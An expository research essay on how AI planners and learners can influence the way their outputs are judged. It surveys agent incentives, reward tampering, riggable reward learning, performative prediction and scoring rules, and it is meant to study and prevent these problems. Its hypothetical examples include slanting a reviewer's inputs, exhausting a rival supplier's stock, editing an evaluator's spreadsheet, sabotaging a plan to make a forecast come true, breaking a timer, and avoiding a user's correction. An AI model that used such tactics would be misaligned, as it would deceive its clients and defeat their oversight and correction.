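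*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines instrumental goals for problems with a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole strategy. To test whether an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X, one starts with a best strategy, changes X to the value it would have had under a different decision, leaves out that decision's other effects, and recalculates the expected reward. The incentive exists if the expected reward changes for every best strategy.

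Suppose the only action the planner can take during the search is to send slanted references. Its best strategy is to send them and propose A, which scores 25. If the reviewer's beliefs were what they would have been without the references, A would score −10. The planner therefore has an incentive to control the reviewer's beliefs. *Agent Incentives* proves that the path test is exact here. Wherever a path runs from the decision through X to the reward, some choice of numbers produces such an incentive.

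The value of control is an older and broader concept than the instrumental control incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes a definition of it as the most a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. The planner would gain if a strike closed B's factory, so the strike has value of control. But if the planner cannot cause a strike, it has no instrumental control incentive, and the strike's value of control doesn't help predict what the planner will do.

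A diagram doesn't show how strong the incentives are. The supplier diagram would look the same if using up B's stock earned 3 points instead of 30. The definition also leaves out side effects, such as the data left in a cache that made a program look faster.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same analysis to training over many steps. They prove that an ordinarily trained agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained on each step separately has such incentives only for the current step. Training a planner one step at a time would mean rewarding the query or the order for how useful it looks to an overseer at the time, with no credit for the final score. The agent might still try to influence the overseer, because it gains by making its current action look useful.

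### Today's reward function or the later one

A planner that can change its evaluator can predict the verdict on a future plan using either the current standards or the ones that will be in force when the evaluator judges the plan. Changing the standards can raise the predicted score only if the planner uses the later ones.

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in use at that time. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time k tries to maximise the sum, over later times t, of

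R(S_t; Θ_t).

If it can change Θ_t to something easier to satisfy, it has a possible reason to do so. The alternative is to maximise the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k),

which judges every future state by the reward function in use now. The agent can still change later reward functions, but the changed versions no longer count in its calculation. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs able to rewrite any part of their own code. For the venue planner with access to the committee's spreadsheet, it means predicting the riverside hall's score with the original weights. Raising the weight on distance from the railway station then gains nothing.

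This creates a new difficulty, because the agent may later follow a different reward function from the one it follows now. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

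An ordinary agent switches both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward function leaves the switches alone, but whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its later actions would still follow the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects it on the way, and it collects diamonds as intended.

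A planner like the rock-collecting one might interfere with the review without changing the evaluator's criteria, for example by keeping the committee from discussing whether its weights are sensible. Everitt and colleagues therefore see a choice between protecting the reward function from accidents and letting the user change it.

Indifference also has a drawback. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises 2016 work by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter on agents that can modify themselves. They found self-modification harmless when an agent judges the future by its current utility function and anticipates how modification would change its behaviour. An agent that judged the future by its later utility function was dangerous. One that ignored the effects of modification was also at risk, because it did not care whether it modified itself.

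Keeping today's reward function does not prevent either harmful action in the supplier example. After the order, B really has no stock, so it would score lower under the original criteria. The slanted references may change only the information the reviewer uses, not the reviewer's criteria, in which case A would still score 85 under the original criteria.

To address false or misleading inputs, Everitt and colleagues examine Bill Hibbard's (2012) proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera can still know that no diamond is there. Similarly, a planner that selected the references knows that A is worth 50. If the score used the planner's current beliefs about the world as it was before the search, doing nothing would score 10, the query would score 20, and either harmful action followed by a proposal of A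 would score −10, as the client wants.

The difficulty is reading the planner's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that are both 90% confident in the same fact. One records this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function built for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. The proposal also requires that the agent observe enough about the task to form accurate beliefs.

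### Learning the criteria without steering them

So far the planner has known the client's criteria from the start, but often it has to ask for them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while they are already trying to maximise it. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever answer comes first. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is.

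If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change what it can expect to learn. The child will ask the mother even if it loses 1 point by doing so, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from the father's answer. Yet asking the mother is worse by either standard, because the penalty applies whichever career is right. A planner that knows which of two managers prefers supplier A can do the same by choosing which manager to ask.

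One possible remedy is to require that the agent's actions leave the expected result of learning unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process that meets this requirement *unriggable* and show that it can still go wrong. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its side loses instead. With or without the swap, the goal is a white victory with probability one half, so the expected result of learning is unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

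The stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. Facts about the environment determine the right goal, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history of actions and observations h is the sum, over possible environments μ, of

P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's experience can change its beliefs about which environment it is in, but it can't change which goal goes with each environment. This is a formal version of accepting what the agent learned and excluding what it changed, but it covers only the criteria for judging a plan, not the whole evaluation.

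Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now, but the agent can write that reward itself. If the agent is told instead to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, writing a new one achieves nothing.

They compared this counterfactual method with ordinary learning in a small grid, running each version 1,000 times. The correct career was whatever the mother would say. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either of them. As long as it didn't know the answer, it could count half the banker's reward, so it went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct standard. The counterfactual agent earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent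 and equally likely to be either career, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer. It earned an average of 5.2 by its own calculation but 2.45 by the correct standard. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

An agent of this kind can still do harm to get information. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. It may also disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined world without the agent's influence. For example, it might disregard a reviewer who sensibly changes their mind about what matters after reading an honest report. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

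## How is this related to predictions that change what they predict?

A forecast can change the event it describes even if no one tampers with anything. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will probably default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Researchers call such predictions performative. The mathematics of performative predictions is far more developed than that of planners that influence how their own plans are judged, and some of it also applies to those planners.

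*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of predictions that change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the number ŷ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R has no sudden jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal at a point where ŷ = R(ŷ). A forecaster who publishes this number will be right, even though publishing it changed the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished public predictions from private ones, which can't change events because nobody acts on them.

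### Models that shape their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Training normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They instead let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is on a case z. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data it induces:

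PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it induces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. It may not be the best fit to the data it induces, because its low risk may come from making the data easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. For squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting μ and ε both to 0.2 gives these results:

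| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Only the stable model's forecast is accurate. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, which makes heads more likely. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast.

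An organisation that simply keeps retraining will reach the stable model in this example. Starting from θ = 0.2, it gets 0.24, then 0.248, and each round cuts the remaining distance to 0.25 to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by a given amount, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The data must therefore respond weakly enough to the model. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjusted their finances to look more creditworthy, retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot.

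Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above ½ and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that randomising avoids this problem. An online algorithm updates its model as each new example arrives. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. They proved that choosing at random among the T models such an algorithm produces over T rounds is stable to within Regret(T)/T, however people respond to the predictions. This bound shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret). In the alternating example, a coin toss between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly stable. Half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, so the expected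 squared error is 0.2601, and the best fixed forecast for those data, 0.5, would only reduce it to 0.25.

The result concerns a mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo cite work showing that when predictions have a strong influence, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable, even if one exists.

Stability prevents a runaway feedback loop but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model sees never contradict it. Accuracy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass a very demanding test of calibration on the data it induces while having the highest possible performative risk. Suppose an event's probability always matches the published forecast. Every forecast is then accurate, but a forecast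 of 50% has the largest expected squared error. A client who compares a planner's forecasts with the results can see whether they came true, but not whether the planner could have brought about something better.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to lower performative risk. Suppose an organisation currently uses model φ and replaces it with model θ. The new model's risk is

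PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ].

The first term is the new model's loss on the existing data, and reducing it is ordinary *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, which is called *steering*. If the organisation in the coin example replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the first term is 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.188. Steering contributes −0.011, which brings the total down to 0.183, so the optimal model has a lower loss only because it changes the coin.

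A video platform can improve its predictions by learning which videos a visitor likes. It can also display a video prominently because its model predicts a click, which makes the click more likely. How much it can influence clicks this way depends on its *performative power*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use to measure how much a platform can steer participants through its predictions. They suggest using this measure in antitrust investigations. A small website whose recommendations everyone ignores has almost no performative power, so it can improve its predictions only by learning.

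The distinction between learning and steering also applies to a planner. In the supplier example, the planner was learning when it queried B's delivery record and steering when it used up B's stock. How much a planner can steer, its counterpart to performative power, depends on its permissions. It can steer very little with only read access to a company's files, but a good deal with a purchasing account and an email address. A client can often estimate this before the search begins, without knowing what the planner will try to do.

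### Scoring a single forecast

A planner often gives one estimate with its plan, such as an 80% chance that a database migration will finish on time. A scoring rule turns such a forecast and the eventual result into a number. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the standard definition. Let S(r, p) be the expected score of an expert who reports r and believes p. The rule is *proper* if honesty is a best choice, so that

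S(p, p) ≥ S(r, p) for every r and p.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every report other than the expert's true belief has a lower expected score, given that belief. One example is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. An expert who gave an event 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't.

This definition assumes that the report does not change p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped this assumption. They write f(p) for what the expert would believe after making the forecast p. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people react to it. They use this as their standard for honesty because a client can rely on such a forecast.

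In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability is p, the true one becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of −0.325, and the forecast of 60% has −0.673. The highest expected score, −0.252, comes from a forecast of about 97%, which is not a fixed point because it raises the true probability to only about 94%. An AI that sought the highest score would therefore make a bank run almost certain and still slightly overstate its probability.

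Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule there are situations where, as in this example, the best-scoring forecast differs from the fixed point. This can happen even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

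They also showed that the error is at most L_f L_G/γ, where L_f measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, and L_G and γ describe the steepness and curvature of the scoring rule. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations with a common quadratic rule, errors often exceeded 5 to 10%.

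In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) similarly found that, for yes-or-no events, strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the world through their forecasts. Chan added audits to the model, in which a user can examine the expert's work and penalize the expert if it fails, and found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

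### Forecasters who can act on the outcome

The newspaper's AI could influence the bank only by publishing a number. A planner that can act during its search can influence events even if its forecast has no effect on them. Suppose the planner always forecasts honestly, and its score is the logarithmic score of its forecast that its plan will succeed.

If the plan has a 50% chance of success, the expected score is

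0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the planner acts beforehand to make success 95% likely, it is

0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.199.

If the planner instead makes failure 95% likely and forecasts a 5% chance of success, the expected score is again −0.199, because it is the sum of the same two terms in the opposite order. The planner can therefore score well by making the outcome predictable, whether good or bad. Sabotage may well be easier, since a planner that can't make a database migration reliable may still be able to cancel the login of the engineer assigned to it.

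*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this problem in prediction markets, where people profit from correct forecasts. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may reward an employee for sabotaging the product. The paper calls a scoring rule *principal-aligned* if it gives experts no reason to harm the principal, the person or organisation that wants the forecast, and characterises all the proper rules with this property.

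One such rule adds a bonus for success to the score. This doesn't affect honesty, because the bonus for a success is the same whatever the forecast was. With the logarithmic score, a bonus of more than 1.10 is enough to stop a planner from lowering the chance of success from 50% to 5%. But no fixed bonus works for every plan. With a bonus of 2, a planner whose plan has a 1% chance of success still gains by reducing it to 0.1%, because its expected score rises by 0.048 while its expected bonus falls by only 0.018.

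The quadratic score does better. It gives an honest forecaster an expected score of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of success. Adding a bonus of 2 for success turns this into

p² + (1 − p)² + 2p = 2p² + 1,

which rises with p everywhere. A plan with a 5% chance of success now scores 1.005, one with a 50% chance scores 1.5, and one with a 95% chance scores 2.805. The planner still does best by forecasting honestly, and it never gains by making its plan less likely to succeed.

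Paying for good results costs more when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues proved that with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism can in the worst case cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. In the kind of market Boutilier describes, each trader pays off the previous one, so the principal pays only for the final forecast. But to prevent sabotage, the principal has to give every trader who could do damage a large enough stake in success.

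Boutilier notes that the experts in this model act after they report their forecasts, whereas a planner that acts during its search does so before reporting. For a single expert, the order makes little difference to the incentive, because the expert can choose the action and the forecast together. The order does matter for supervision, because a client who has read a forecast knows which outcome to protect, while a client supervising a search has no forecast yet to help them decide where to look.

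Software teams face a milder version of the problem when programmers estimate how long their own work will take. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) models a worker who shares information with a manager, who then predicts the completion time. The worker can't finish sooner than their best effort allows, but can easily finish later. Suppose a task is equally likely to take two or six days at best effort, and the score is minus the squared error. An honest forecast of four days scores −4 in either case. If they instead forecast six days, and the worker pretends to be busy until day six whenever the task takes two, the score is a perfect 0.

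Bacon and colleagues found rules that reward both accuracy and speed. One family has the form

f(x) + 2cxx̂ − cx̂²,

where x̂ is the forecast and x the actual time. The constant c is positive, and f must fall steeply enough that finishing later always lowers the score. For tasks of under ten days, f(x) = −20x and c = 1 will do. The honest forecast of four days now scores −64 on average, and the padded six days scores −84. This works because the worker prefers to finish early whatever the manager has predicted, so the only way left to improve the score is to forecast accurately.

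A planner also recommends what to do, which creates another problem even if it takes no action during the search. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. Suppose the best action leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a quadratic score, the expert expects 0.25 for recommending the best action and 1 for the bad one. (Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes to remove this incentive by making several advisers compete.)

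Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment rule always encourages a good recommendation only if the client in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the project, which pay in proportion to how well the client does. The client can set the share prices so that the number the expert buys shows how valuable the expert thinks the project is. But the client can't reward accuracy about anything beyond the expected value of the recommended action without weakening the incentive to recommend well. If there are several experts, the client must not let any of them bet against the project, because they could then profit from its failure.

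Shares also discourage harmful actions during the search, such as removing a rival plan that would have served the client better. All of this depends on measuring the client's success correctly. If the planner can alter the sales figures that determine what its shares pay, a larger stake gives it a stronger reason to do so.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Performative prediction and search-time action share a mathematical structure in which the system's choice affects its score both through the answer it gives and through the world in which that answer is judged. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can be treated as performative prediction, with the agent's whole policy as θ and the states it visits and the actions it takes as the data. A planner's search also fits this description. But most of the useful theorems don't apply at that level of generality,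 because they require the data to respond weakly and smoothly to changes in θ, and a single order for the last of a supplier's stock can change the data sharply.

Neither kind of influence has to be harmful. Some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the districts want these predictions to prove wrong. Likewise, most committees would welcome the refundable hold on the riverside hall.

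The most important difference is that in performative prediction, the influence reaches the outcome through the prediction that people receive. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes this precise for a large class of cases, in which a model affects a person's outcome only through its prediction for that person. Two models that give a loan applicant the same risk score, for example, have the same effect on the applicant.

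A planner that acts during the search can change the world even if nobody reads its plan. Suppose two planners submit the same conference proposal, word for word, but one has only read the venues' websites while the other has placed holds on every free date at the university. The committee's options depend on which planner wrote the proposal. Keeping a prediction private, as Grunberg and Modigliani imagined, prevents it from changing what it predicts, but keeping the second planner's proposal private would not release the dates. For the same reason, a counterfactual oracle, an AI that earns its score only when nobody reads its answer, would still need some restriction on what it does before answering.

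Acting first can also change which plans deserve approval. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, model an AI agent that wants approval for an action and must forecast whether it will succeed. The client gains u_s if an approved action succeeds, u_f if it fails, and u_d if the client withholds approval. The client should approve if the probability of success is above

p_min = (u_d − u_f)/(u_s − u_f).

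With u_s = 30, u_f = −70 and u_d = 0, this threshold is 70%. An agent with a 50% chance of success may have an incentive to exaggerate, but the scoring rule penalizes exaggeration. In this model the agent chooses only what to report. If it could also act beforehand to remove the client's best alternative, lowering the value of withholding approval from 0 to −30, the threshold would fall to 40%. The agent could then truthfully report 50% and win approval from a client who was reasoning correctly. Penalties for inaccurate forecasts would not discourage this, because the forecast is accurate.

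Another difference is that the basic theory assumes past deployments have no lasting effect, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. A planner's actions can leave lasting changes, which then become part of the starting conditions for its next search. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to settings that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but it still concerns an average over many rounds. A company that moves its database once has no later rounds in which its planner's behaviour could stabilise.

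Performative prediction does not cover changes to the scorer. In its formula for performative risk, the data can change but the loss function ℓ stays fixed. A planner that edits the committee's spreadsheet changes how the venues are scored without changing the venues themselves.

In practice, the boundary depends on what z represents. If z is whether a delivery arrived on time, editing the delivery log corrupts the measurement of z but doesn't change z. If z is defined as whatever the log contains, the same edit changes D(θ), just as faster lorries would. An analyst who has only the log can't tell whether the lorries went faster or the log was edited, so someone has to check the deliveries themselves.

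The boundary can also blur when the outcome a planner forecasts is the reviewers' own verdict. Suppose a planner, halfway through its search, tells the committee that the riverside hall has a 90% chance of approval. If the message leads members to vote for the hall to avoid being in the minority, the forecast is performative in the ordinary sense. Sending it was also a search-time action that changed the evaluator without making the hall any better.

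## Does a planner need goals of its own to do this?

It seems that only a planner with goals of its own would interfere with how its plans are judged. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 essay on tools and agents, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argues that a planner does not need such goals. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which has no instruction to maximise anything in the world. He therefore saw no reason for it to trick anyone, and thought it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something.

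Karnofsky had sketched the idea as a short program a year earlier, in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each action on a fixed list, and reports the action with the highest score. It does not interact with the outside world before it reports.

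Tallinn worried about the act of predicting itself, because a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware "in order to produce the answer or test its correctness". He suggested asking anyone who designs such a system what guarantees that it will cause no harmful side effects while working on an extremely hard question from a user, such as a famous open problem in mathematics. Karnofsky replied that arguments like this had never made sense to him, except perhaps when applied to a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data.

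That exception is easy to miss, but it covers any planner that queries suppliers, runs tests or asks reviewers what they want.

### What it takes to report a plan

Yudkowsky argues in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "just show the user a plan" sounds safe only because it is stated in English. A programmer has to specify how the system chooses what to show. The system could, for example, model the user and the world, predict how accurate the user's beliefs will be after each possible explanation, and pick the explanation with the best predicted result. This is a search over ways of affecting a person. In one example, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that they will certainly die of it soon. The patient loses hope and dies, which makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

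In the comments, Karnofsky made the proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and acts to maximise expected reward. Karnofsky's version would compute the best policy but contain no code for carrying it out. A fixed routine with no goal of its own would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would study the answers, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

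Yudkowsky raised two difficulties. First, AIXI's reward is part of its sensory input, and nobody knew how to make it pursue something beyond that input, such as a bridge. Second, no simple routine could print its policy, because AIXI may represent the world in any terms. The routine would also have to select which effects to mention. Suppose two plans both rescue a grandmother from a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. The routine may leave this out if it isn't built to treat music as important, but it would never finish if it had to list every effect.

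Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also works from limited data and by methods its users couldn't follow, yet its map makes the reasoning clear. He said programmers had repeatedly solved such problems by building software and trying it out, and asked why this should stop working. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was much too simple an example to settle the matter.

Language models support part of each position. They explain plans in plain English, as Karnofsky expected software to do, but they don't use a fixed routine to do it. Developers train the models partly on human ratings, so optimising for people's reactions shapes the wording of the explanations.

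In a 2021 discussion of a similar question, Richard Ngo separated "solving intellectual problems" from "achieving outcomes in the world", and pointed out that the language model GPT-3 could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, regardless of how programmers label it in code comments. He also expected that solving hard problems would involve searching for inputs that lead to high-scoring results. Both could be right about a planner built from a language model. The model on its own may only predict text, while the harness around it runs many attempts and keeps those that score well.

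### Limits on the search

Eric Drexler's proposal limits what the search can use, so it depends less on whether a system has goals. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) describes specialised systems that explore solutions to given problems, compute with assigned resources, and finish by delivering an answer. The EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) similarly describes today's AI as performing tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources".

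Drexler's worked example is an engineering system. One component turns a conversation with the user into a formal specification, others generate candidate designs, and others test the designs in simulation and score them. Any component can start each task from the same saved state, carrying nothing over from the last one. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers. A machine limited to one processor and ten minutes plays the best move it has found, provided those limits hold.

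But limiting a planner's computing does little to limit its influence. A venue planner with one processor and ten minutes has plenty of time to email the treasurer. Drexler's engineering system would prevent this by trying the candidates in simulation, where there is no treasurer to email. He lists internet access among the risks that need further study, and concedes that means-ends reasoning forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

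Specialisation was meant to provide further protection, since a bridge-design system that has never learned about committees can't lobby one. This protection is weaker now. Drexler's later *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* acknowledges that he had envisioned a separate system for each service, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and hold a conversation. A company that asks such a model for a bridge design is using a system that can also write persuasive emails.

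### Plans judged as if followed, and outputs judged by their effects

A planner can search for a plan that would work if people followed it, or for an output that will produce the result once people have seen it. Commenters on *Tools versus agents* discuss the difference with the example of advice on building a sturdy bridge. In symbols, a planner might rank plans by

A(p) = the value of the result if people carry out plan p,

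or rank outputs by

B(o) = the value of what happens after the planner delivers output o.

Under A, an excellent design keeps its high score even if the committee would hate it. Making the proposal more persuasive doesn't raise the score, because the calculation already assumes that people follow the proposal. Under B, the committee's reaction counts, so a misleading proposal for a decent bridge can beat an honest proposal for a better one. B's one advantage is that it gives a low score to monstrous plans that nobody would carry out.

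Ranking by A doesn't remove every bias. Stuart Armstrong observes in the same essay that a capable AI is useful for almost any project, so plans that keep people coming back to it for advice will tend to score well. Even if the AI has no preferences, the plans it ranks highest will still tend to involve using it.

The difference between A and B concerns the final output, but a planner that acts during its search also produces every step before that. Suppose the venue planner ranks halls by A, that is, by how well the conference would go in each. Its harness chooses search steps by the final score they lead to, and that score compares the proposed hall with the best alternative still available. Placing holds on the university's dates raises the score, so the harness favours placing them. The proposal is judged as if it were followed, but the harness judges the search steps by their effects,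 including their effects on the comparison.

### The minimal conditions

A planner can come to influence its verdict regularly, without any goal beyond its task, if three conditions hold:

1. Its steps have effects outside its own computation.
2. Something selects its behaviour, or trains it, on the final verdict.
3. Credit for the verdict reaches the steps that came before it.

An accident such as leftover data in a cache requires only the first of these, but nothing then makes the accident more common.

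Selection can spread a behavior quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2% of a planner's runs place holds on the rival venue for no particular reason. The committee approves 90% of the plans from those runs and 50% of the rest. The developer trains the next version to behave like the approved runs, and holds now appear in 3.5% of its runs. After seven such rounds, they appear in more than half. The planner never has to represent the fact that holds help, and the developer may not know it either.

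Selection can also work without any training. Suppose a harness runs eight attempts, each in its own copy of a software project, and submits the one with the highest score. If 2% of attempts accidentally break the timer in a way that guarantees the top score, about 15% of submissions will come from such an attempt.

A planner that predicts how its plan will be judged and uses that prediction to choose its steps meets the same conditions within a single search. It has a goal in the limited sense that it aims for a high score on this plan, but it doesn't need goals for anything that happens afterwards.

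Rewarding each step separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their test-writing model, weakens the third condition. Many agents are not trained this way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking by agents partly to sparse supervision, and notes that checking only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

### Learners that changed their own data

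Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection alone could produce this kind of behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own data. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does learn it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method might reveal a hidden incentive.

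One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now but lowers it by 1 in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the situation it will face later, much as a planner might work to prepare a favourable review.

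Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and each agent's short-sighted learning rule had not changed.

This happens because the copying step compared agents only by their reward in the last round of the interval. As the table shows, a steady cooperator gets 0 in that round and a steady defector gets −0.5, so the cooperators are copied. The last round's reward counts in favor of the agent's whole way of behaving, including the earlier move that made that round easy.

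In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error later. Ordinary training again almost never led to the manipulative forecast, while population-based training often did.

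The researchers also found a remedy that worked in both tests. *Context swapping* moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next agent to arrive benefits from its cooperation. This reduced the behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, although in the prisoner's dilemma, groups of ten agents copied after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The same behavior also appeared without selection between agents. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, with no copying and no weight on future rewards. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly experiences cooperating after earlier cooperation and defecting after earlier defection, which makes cooperating look better than it is.

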